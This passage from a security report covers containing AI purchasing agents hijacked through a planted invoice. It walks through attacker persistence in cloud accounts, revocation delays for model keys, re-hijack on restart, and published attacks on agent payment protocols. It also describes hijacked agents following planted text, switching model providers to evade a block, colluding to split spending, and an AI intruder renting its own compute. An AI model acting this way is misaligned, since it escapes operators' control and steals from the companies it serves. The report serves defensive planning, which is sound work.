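The attackers also made the machines hard to remove. They created 14 scaling groups, each with a target of 20 machines and a maximum of 999. A scaling group soon replaces any machine that stops, including one the victim shuts down. The attackers also switched on a setting that prevents anyone from deleting a machine without first switching the setting off. Finally, they created a small program that anyone on the internet could start without logging in, and a new user with its own key and permission to send email.

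Revoking the stolen credentials would have ended none of this. A victim would have had to work in roughly this order:

1. Revoke the stolen credentials, and any users, roles and keys that the intruder created.
2. Delete the scaling groups, so they don't replace the machines.
3. Switch off the protection against deletion and shut down the machines.
4. Delete the intruder's other programs, including those in regions that the company doesn't normally use.

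At their initial targets, the 14 groups would run 280 machines. If each machine cost €1 an hour, they would cost €126 in 27 minutes. If the company revoked the role after 27 minutes but the machines kept running unnoticed until the bill arrived 30 days later, it would owe about €201,600. With a quota of two machines, enough for a monthly forecast, it would owe €1,440 for the same period.

Amazon can act when it learns of a leaked key, but it leaves the running machines alone. Clark (2024), *AWS Launches Improvements for Key Quarantine Policy*, reports that Amazon restricts keys it suspects are stolen and has extended the list of actions it blocks. Amazon describes the restriction as "not impacting the existing resources". Leaving those resources running is a sensible default, because Amazon can't always tell a customer's forecasting job from a thief's mining program, but the customer still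 has to carry out steps 2 to 4. Amazon notifies the customer and opens a support case, but this helps little if nobody reads the message.

The attackers looked for machines with graphics processors, which can also run language models. An AI intruder that installed a model on one of these machines would no longer need the purchasing agent, so Premise 1 would fail.

### Keys for the language model

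An intruder who copies the model-service key may be able to read the company's data as well as run up its bill. Leon, of the security company Aikido, points out that a key for Google's Gemini language model can give access to uploaded files and stored conversations.

Leon measured how long Google's keys keep working after they are deleted. In ten trials, he created a key, deleted it and then sent three to five requests per second until Google had refused them all for several minutes. He also tested two other types of credential.

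| Google credential | How long it worked after deletion |
|---|---|
| API key | 8 to 23 minutes, median about 16 |
| New type of Gemini key | About 1 minute |
| Service-account key | About 5 seconds |

The older type of API key would raise the prepared company's cut-off time from 27 minutes to as much as 35. Ten trials are too few to establish a maximum, and Leon suggests allowing 30 minutes. The results for the other two types show that a company of Google's size can revoke keys much faster. Google closed his report without planning a fix. Leon's understanding is that Google considers the delay a known property of the system, not a security flaw.

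The success rate for requests using the deleted keys fluctuated instead of falling steadily. One minute after deletion, 79% of requests succeeded in one trial and 5% in another, depending on which of Google's servers had registered the deletion. From machines in the United States and Europe, about half of the requests succeeded over the whole period, which is enough for an agent to keep working. If each request has a 49% chance of succeeding and the agent's software tries up to three times, it gets an answer 87% of the time.

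When a user deletes a key, Google's console displays a message that the key no longer works and removes it from view. The company running the purchasing agent can still check its usage records, which show accepted requests for each key. It can also restrict the key in advance. Google Cloud recommends limiting which websites, internet addresses and programs may use an API key. If the agent's key works only from the company's own server, a thief elsewhere can't use it, even if Google is slow to delete it.

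If an intruder is inside the agent, the company can block the server's connection to the model provider, which takes effect at once and doesn't require waiting for Google. Planted text acts only through the model, so without it the agent can't choose an email to send or a file to open, even though its other four credentials still work. An intruder with no model of its own can then do nothing more, and the company can take its time finding those credentials.

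The block also has to cover any substitute model, because some agents switch to a second provider when the first doesn't respond, and a hijacked agent would do the same. The block doesn't affect anything the agent has already set in motion, such as scheduled jobs. It also doesn't stop an intruder who has copied the agent's other credentials and has a person or another model to use them. The model connection is still the best thing to cut first, but the company also has to revoke the other credentials.

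### Many operators at once

An attacker can send the same invoice to thousands of companies, many of which may run the same purchasing software on the same model. Three parties could then stop the agents.

| Who acts | What it can stop | What it can see |
|---|---|---|
| Each operator | Its own agent and that agent's credentials | Its own logs |
| The supplier of the shared software | Every agent that it runs for customers, and every token that it holds for them | Unusual activity across its customers |
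| The model provider | The model's answers to any customer | The same planted text arriving from many customers |

Each operator has clear authority over its own agent, but we have no reason to expect them all to act quickly. If half of the operators that still had a hijacked agent cut it off each day, 1,000 hijacked agents would fall to about 30 after five days and to one after ten. Real operators probably differ more in how quickly they act, judging by how many website owners left their keys working after Demir and colleagues warned them. If the remaining agents can send planted text to others, a few slow operators could keep the attack going for everyone.

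A software supplier can cut off access much faster, as Salesloft did in the Drift breach, provided it runs the agents or holds their tokens. If customers run the software on their own machines, the supplier can only publish a corrected version and hope they install it. The supplier may also be the source of the problem, for example if an intruder has tampered with its latest update.

The model provider can act against agents built by many suppliers. It could refuse any request that contains the planted text, which would let the agents continue their other work, but an attacker who saw that the text no longer worked could reword it. The provider could also suspend the affected customers' accounts. It can't revoke mailbox tokens or cloud roles, because it didn't issue them, and it has no control over agents that use another company's model or run a downloaded one on their own machines.

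The parties with the best evidence often lack the authority to act on it. In the mining campaign, AWS recognised the attack because its engineers saw similar techniques in several customers' accounts, a pattern no single customer could have seen. AWS alerted the customers, but under its division of responsibilities they had to secure their own accounts. Some issuers revoke leaked credentials themselves. Cloudflare's *Securing non-human identities* introduces tokens in a format that scanners can recognise, and automatic revocation of leaked ones.

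Confirming that a key has leaked is easy, but confirming that an agent has been hijacked usually isn't. Suppose a model provider serves 100,000 agents, of which 1,000 are hijacked, and its detector finds 95% of the hijacked agents but wrongly flags 1% of the others. If the provider cut off every flagged agent, it would stop 950 hijacked agents and 990 healthy ones. An hour's delay may be worth accepting for purchasing agents, but it may not be for agents with urgent work.

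Operators and model providers could settle this in advance by contract. The contract could let the provider pause an agent for an hour on specified evidence, such as a known planted instruction followed by an unusual tool call, and require the provider to telephone the operator at once. The provider could then respond within minutes, and the operator, which knows what the agent is for, would decide whether to revoke the agent's credentials or restart it. Operators whose agents do urgent work could choose to be warned without the pause.

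### A second hijack after the restart

After cutting off the purchasing agent, the company will want to restart it because invoices are piling up. If the company only issues five new credentials and restarts the agent, it may reread the same invoice in the mailbox and follow the same white text, which would give the intruder control of the agent and its new credentials.

If the restarted agent followed the planted text 80% of the time and the company restarted it after every hijack, it could expect five hijacks in all. At 27 minutes each, the total exposure would be two and a quarter hours instead of 27 minutes. OpenAI had a similar problem when agents found a new way out through its rebuilt package store.

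An intruder can regain access after being cut off. Google Cloud tells operators to wait at least 60 minutes before re-enabling a disabled service account, because a stolen token that hasn't expired would start working again. It also warns that an intruder who still has access to a user's computer may copy the new tokens as soon as the user signs in again.

A safer restart would go as follows:

1. Remove the planted invoice and any similar messages from the mailbox.
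2. Start a clean copy of the agent, without the old copy's memory or saved conversations.
3. Give it test credentials that open nothing valuable, and show it the original invoice many times.
4. Take away the permissions that did the damage, for example by requiring a person's approval for payments to a new account.
5. Wait until the old tokens have expired, then issue new credentials.

The test in step 3 can show that the weakness remains, but it can't prove that it's gone. An agent that follows the white text 1% of the time has a 37% chance of passing 100 trials in a row, and the attacker can later send an invoice with different wording. The narrower permissions in step 4 protect the company whether or not the weakness remains.

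## How quickly the ability to pay could be cut off

The purchasing agent's last credential is the card token it uses to pay suppliers. After a hijack, the company has to revoke the token to prevent further payments, stop any payment still in progress, and try to recover any money the intruder has already received, though it may not succeed.

### How far each type of payment can be reversed

Similar agents may pay by bank transfer or with stablecoins, digital tokens that a company issues on a blockchain and promises to exchange for ordinary money. The times below are typical but vary between banks and countries.

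| Payment | Blocking the next one | Stopping one in progress | Recovering money already sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card token | The company, payment service or card issuer, within minutes | The merchant, until it settles the charge, often the same day | A refund from the merchant, or a dispute through the card issuer, over weeks or months |
| Ordinary bank transfer | The company or its bank, within minutes | The bank, until it sends the money, often for some hours | The bank asks the recipient's bank to return it, over days or weeks |
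| Instant bank transfer | The company or its bank, within minutes | Almost nobody, because it takes seconds | The same request, though the thief may have moved the money |
| Stablecoin | The wallet's owner, within minutes, or the stablecoin's issuer, often after hours or days | Nobody, once the network has confirmed it | The issuer may freeze the thief's tokens |

The prepared company from the last section, with a cut-off time of 27 minutes, could still stop an ordinary transfer that its bank sends in the afternoon. It could not stop an instant transfer, which has to arrive within ten seconds under EU rules. A company can therefore have its agent pay new recipients only by ordinary transfer, and honest suppliers will rarely mind waiting a few hours.

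A company has the best chance of recovering stolen money if it was paid by card. The thief has to pose as a merchant to receive a card payment, and the thief's payment processor may hold the money for some days. But the company gave the agent the token, so the card issuer may treat the payment as authorised and reject the company's dispute. Many laws on unauthorised payments protect consumers better than companies. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* lists the user, the agent's developer, the merchant and the card issuer among those who might be accountable if an agent makes a wrong payment.

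### Google's signed mandates

Google introduced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in 2025. Version 0.2, released in April 2026, is designed on the assumption that nobody can prevent prompt injection and that any language model could be an attacker. It relies on mandates, which are signed statements of what an agent may buy and how much it may pay. A checkout mandate is for the merchant, and a payment mandate is for the companies that handle the money. A mandate is open while it only sets conditions, and closed once it covers one particular purchase.

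Suppose the office manager wants the purchasing agent to buy printer paper from either of two shops by Friday, for at most $500:

1. The agent drafts an open checkout mandate and an open payment mandate with these conditions.
2. A screen that no language model controls shows them to the manager. She approves, and the software behind the screen signs them. They name the agent's public key, so no other program can use them.
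3. The manager leaves. The agent fills a cart, and the shop signs the list of goods and the price.
4. The agent signs closed mandates for this cart. Both contain a hash of the shop's signed list, so neither works for another purchase.
5. The agent sends the payment mandates to a credential provider, such as a digital wallet. The provider checks the conditions and returns a payment token.
6. The shop checks the checkout mandates and charges the token through its payment processor.
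7. The shop and the processor return signed receipts.

If the manager is present at the end, she can approve the finished cart herself instead.

AP2 has no message for revoking a mandate. It recommends that mandates expire as soon as is practical and that agents' developers give users a way to manage active mandates. After a hijack, the company would have to get the credential provider to stop issuing tokens or have the card blocked. The mandates and receipts are evidence in a dispute, but AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* leaves the dispute process to others.

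AP2 also doesn't hold the payment until the goods arrive. *VCAP-AP2* (Stone, 2026), a draft standard, proposes a companion protocol with escrow, in which a third party keeps the payment until delivery. Escrow would give a company more time to stop a fraudulent payment.

More than 60 firms supported AP2 at its launch, according to PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*. Google gave the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry standards body, in April 2026. But in July, Lumar, which tracks how websites adopt such standards, classed AP2 as in early pilots and knew of no verified production use by third parties.

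### OpenAI and Stripe's single-use tokens

The Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP), from OpenAI and the payment company Stripe, passes the merchant a token in place of the card details. For the same printer paper, a purchase would go like this:

1. The assistant, for example ChatGPT, opens a checkout session with the shop.
2. The manager confirms the order.
3. The assistant's platform sends the card details to the shop's payment processor with an allowance, which sets the limits on the payment.
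4. The processor returns a token, and the platform passes it to the shop.
5. The shop charges the token and delivers the paper.

The Agentic Commerce Protocol's technical reference, *Delegate payment*, requires every allowance to name a maximum amount, a currency, one merchant, one checkout session and an expiry time, and the only type of use it permits is "one_time". A thief who copied the token could therefore do little with it. But an intruder who controlled the agent could ask for a new token for each purchase, so the manager's confirmation in step 2 matters more than the token's limits.

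The reference describes an operation for creating a token but none for cancelling one. Unless the processor offers its own way to cancel, the company can only block the card behind the token or wait for the token to expire.

Merchants can also get the tokens from payment companies other than Stripe. Adyen's *Delegated payment spec* documents them, and Checkout.com's *Agentic Commerce Protocol* offers them in beta. Neither page shows how many purchases use them.

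### Visa's signature for agents

Visa announced its Trusted Agent Protocol in October 2025. It builds on the same kind of signed web requests as Web Bot Auth, and it tells a merchant which agent it is dealing with:

1. Visa approves an agent's platform and lists its public key.
2. The agent visits the shop's website. Its signature covers the address of the page and shows whether the agent is browsing or paying. It expires within minutes.
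3. The shop checks the signature against the listed key and rejects repeated ones.
4. The agent supplies its payment details, and the shop charges the card as usual.

A listed agent still produces valid signatures when it follows instructions planted by an attacker. Visa launched the protocol with Cloudflare and other partners, but, as with AP2, having partners is weak evidence of everyday use.

| | AP2 | ACP | Visa's protocol |
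|---|---|---|---|
| Amount | Maximum per payment, and a total budget for repeated ones | Maximum for one payment | Left to the card and its issuer |
| Merchant | A list, if the mandate includes one | One | The signature works for one website |
| Time | Optional expiry date and payment dates | Required expiry time | Minutes for a signature |
| Withdrawal | Through the credential provider or card issuer | Expiry, or blocking the card | Visa can remove the platform's key, and the issuer can block the card |
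| Who bears a loss | The payment network's rules decide, with mandates as evidence | Merchant and processor handle refunds and disputes | Ordinary card rules decide |

The entry on losses under the Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP) comes from its *Delegated Payment Spec*. Removing a platform's key at Visa would affect every customer of that platform, so blocking one card is the better response to one hijacked agent.

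### What spending limits are worth

Suppose the company sets three limits for its purchasing agent: $500 per payment, ten payments an hour and $2,000 a day. The intruder takes as much as it can as early as it can. If the limits apply to any period of 60 minutes and any period of 24 hours, the greatest loss for a cut-off time of T hours is

the smaller of $500 × 10 × ⌈T⌉ and $2,000 × ⌈T/24⌉,

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up to a whole number. The second column of the table shows what an intruder could take at one payment a minute if only the limit per payment applied.

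| Cut-off time | $500 per payment | Also ten payments an hour | Also $2,000 a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | $5,000 | $5,000 | $2,000 |
| 3 hours | $90,000 | $15,000 | $2,000 |
| 2 days | $1,440,000 | $240,000 | $4,000 |

With all three limits, the intruder can reach the daily maximum in four payments, which may take a few seconds. Responding in ten minutes instead of three hours would then save nothing, while halving the daily limit would save $1,000 in either case. Without the daily limit, the faster response would save $10,000. With the limit, the prepared company, which responds in 27 minutes, would lose $2,000, and the unprepared one, which takes 11 days and 9 hours, would lose $24,000.

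The speed of the cutoff matters again if the limit per payment is low. If every payment above $50 needed the manager's approval, an intruder could take at most $500 in ten minutes and $1,500 in three hours.

The company should also ask when the daily limit resets. If it resets at midnight, an intruder starting at 23:55 can take two days' limits, $4,000, in ten minutes. An intrusion lasting two days can span three dates, for a loss of $6,000.

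These limits would also block legitimate payments, such as the €1,840 for invoice 4471, so a person would have to approve larger invoices.

AP2 can express the $500 limit directly. Its budget covers the life of a mandate instead of a day, so each morning the manager would have to approve a new $2,000 mandate that expires that evening. She also has to trust the developer to use the right units, because AP2's documentation defines the maximum per payment in cents but gives its example of a budget in dollars. A developer who entered a $2,000 budget in cents, as 200000, could authorise $200,000.

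### Keeping an accurate count

A daily limit works only if the software counts correctly when several payments arrive together. *Provable Authority* (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026), a paper from a company that sells payment controls, warns that two simultaneous requests can be checked against the same balance. If an agent sends twenty $500 requests at once and each check finds that the agent has spent nothing that day, all twenty could pass, for a loss of $10,000.

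The remedy is to reserve the money in the same step as the check, so that the second request is checked against what remains after the first. *Access Control for Agentic AI* (2026) proves that such reservations keep total spending within the budget, however many helpers the agent uses and however often they retry.

*Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) describes a case in which one helper reserves money and sends a payment request. The system returns the money to the budget before the outcome is certain, and a second helper spends it. The first payment then goes through, so the same money is spent twice. The paper proposes keeping the money reserved until the outcome is known.

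The limit should also apply to the combined spending of all a company's agents. *SoK* (2026), a survey of blockchain payments between agents, points out that colluding agents can split spending among themselves while each obeys its own rules. Ten hijacked agents with a daily limit of $2,000 each could lose $20,000 in a day.

### Published attacks and repairs

Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols*, found that the first version of AP2 did not require verifiers to reject a mandate that had already been used. An attacker, or a program that retries too often, could therefore submit the same mandate several times before it expired. A valid mandate might also work at the wrong merchant.

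Their repair adds two checks. A number in the mandate works only once, and a hash ties the mandate to one task, agent, merchant and type of action. Both are needed because the number alone wouldn't stop a first use at the wrong merchant, and the hash alone wouldn't stop repeated use at the right one. In simulations, the repaired verifier stopped every attack and took about 3.8 milliseconds per check at 10,000 payments a second. The comparison verifier stopped none, but this was inevitable because it checked only signatures and expiry dates.

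Version 0.2 added defences against reuse, but one of them still depends on the agent's own software, which must not sign a second purchase under the same open mandate until it has a receipt rejecting the first. AP2 suggests having ordinary code guard the signing key for this reason. Payment companies are allowed, but not required, to refuse overlapping mandates. A hijacked model with direct access to the key could therefore try to use one mandate at several shops.

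An attacker can also change what the user signs. Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Mandate*, list 48 threats to version 0.2 and rate eight of them as high-risk. In one demonstration, a user asks for a camera costing at most $50:

1. A software update has loosened the instructions of a helper agent that compares mandates with the user's request.
2. A dishonest merchant's catalogue claims that the checkout may need room for up to $80. Its pricing tool returns a range of $50 to $80 and names no recipient.
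3. The shopping agent drafts a mandate with a maximum of $80 and no restriction on who gets the money. The helper doesn't object.
4. The user reads that the camera should cost $50 and that the rest is headroom, and approves.
5. The merchant charges $80.

Every signature in this attack is genuine. Aviv and colleagues recommend that ordinary code rather than a model enforce the user's limit, and that nothing a merchant writes can raise it. The approval screen should show the exact maximum and make clear if the mandate allows payment to anyone. The researchers built their own test system because no complete public deployment of AP2 existed, so their results show that the attacks are possible but not how common they would be.

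*A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (Jiang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used a program to search for sequences of steps that break a stated security rule. It examined AP2, ACP and two other protocols in 86 cases, and 40 of the results were new. Each new result shows that a protocol fails to meet a security rule, but not necessarily that someone could use the failure to steal money.

One of the other protocols, x402, lets a program pay for a web page or service by attaching a signed payment to its request, often in stablecoins. According to x402's own figures, it handled more than 75 million transactions in a recent 30-day period. In one of the cases, a seller delivers as soon as it sees a pending payment on the Cardano blockchain, but the network then drops the payment and the seller gets nothing. The seller can prevent this by waiting for confirmation before delivering.

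Li, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Five Attacks on x402 Agentic Payment Protocol*, obtained services without paying and also caused payments for services that never arrived. Ling, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Free-Riding the Agentic Web*, found four kinds of flaw, one of which allows spending beyond an allowance. That flaw matters most to operators, who may be relying on the allowance to limit losses from a hijacked agent.

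### A wallet whose key the intruder has copied

An agent that pays in stablecoins needs a wallet. The simplest wallet is a private key that controls the funds at one blockchain address. No issuer granted the key, so nobody can revoke it, and anyone with a copy can sign a transfer that the network will carry out.

The best protection is a limit the company sets beforehand. Some wallets are programs on the blockchain that can enforce a daily maximum, a list of recipients or a second signature for large payments. The network applies these rules to every transfer, including those signed with the copied key. A limit in the agent's own software would restrict only the agent, not someone else using the key. The company can also keep a separate owner key away from the agent and use it to remove the agent's key from the wallet. This works much like revocation, provided the agent's key can't change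 the wallet's rules.

The company can limit the loss from a simple wallet by keeping little money in it. If it automatically transfers $2,000 to the wallet each morning, an intruder can take that $2,000 at once and another $2,000 after every transfer until someone stops the transfers.

The company can also try to move the funds before the intruder does. It needs its own copy of the key, a new address under a different key, and a tested script for the transfer. This can work if the company discovers the leak early, for example by finding the key in public code. But an intruder that copied the key to steal will probably empty the wallet within seconds. The old key still works after the move, so the company has to tell everyone who might send money to the old address to stop.

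As a last resort, the company can turn to the stablecoin's issuer. The issuers of USDT and USDC, the two largest stablecoins, can block an address from transferring their tokens. Blocking the company's own address protects what is left in it but also locks the company out, so it is better to move the remaining funds and ask the issuer to block the thief's address. The issuer will want evidence and may wait for a request from the police or a court. Meanwhile, the thief can exchange the tokens for a cryptocurrency that has no issuer, such as bitcoin.

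An AI intruder could also spend stolen cryptocurrency on computing power of its own. At $1 an hour, $2,000 would rent a machine for 83 days.
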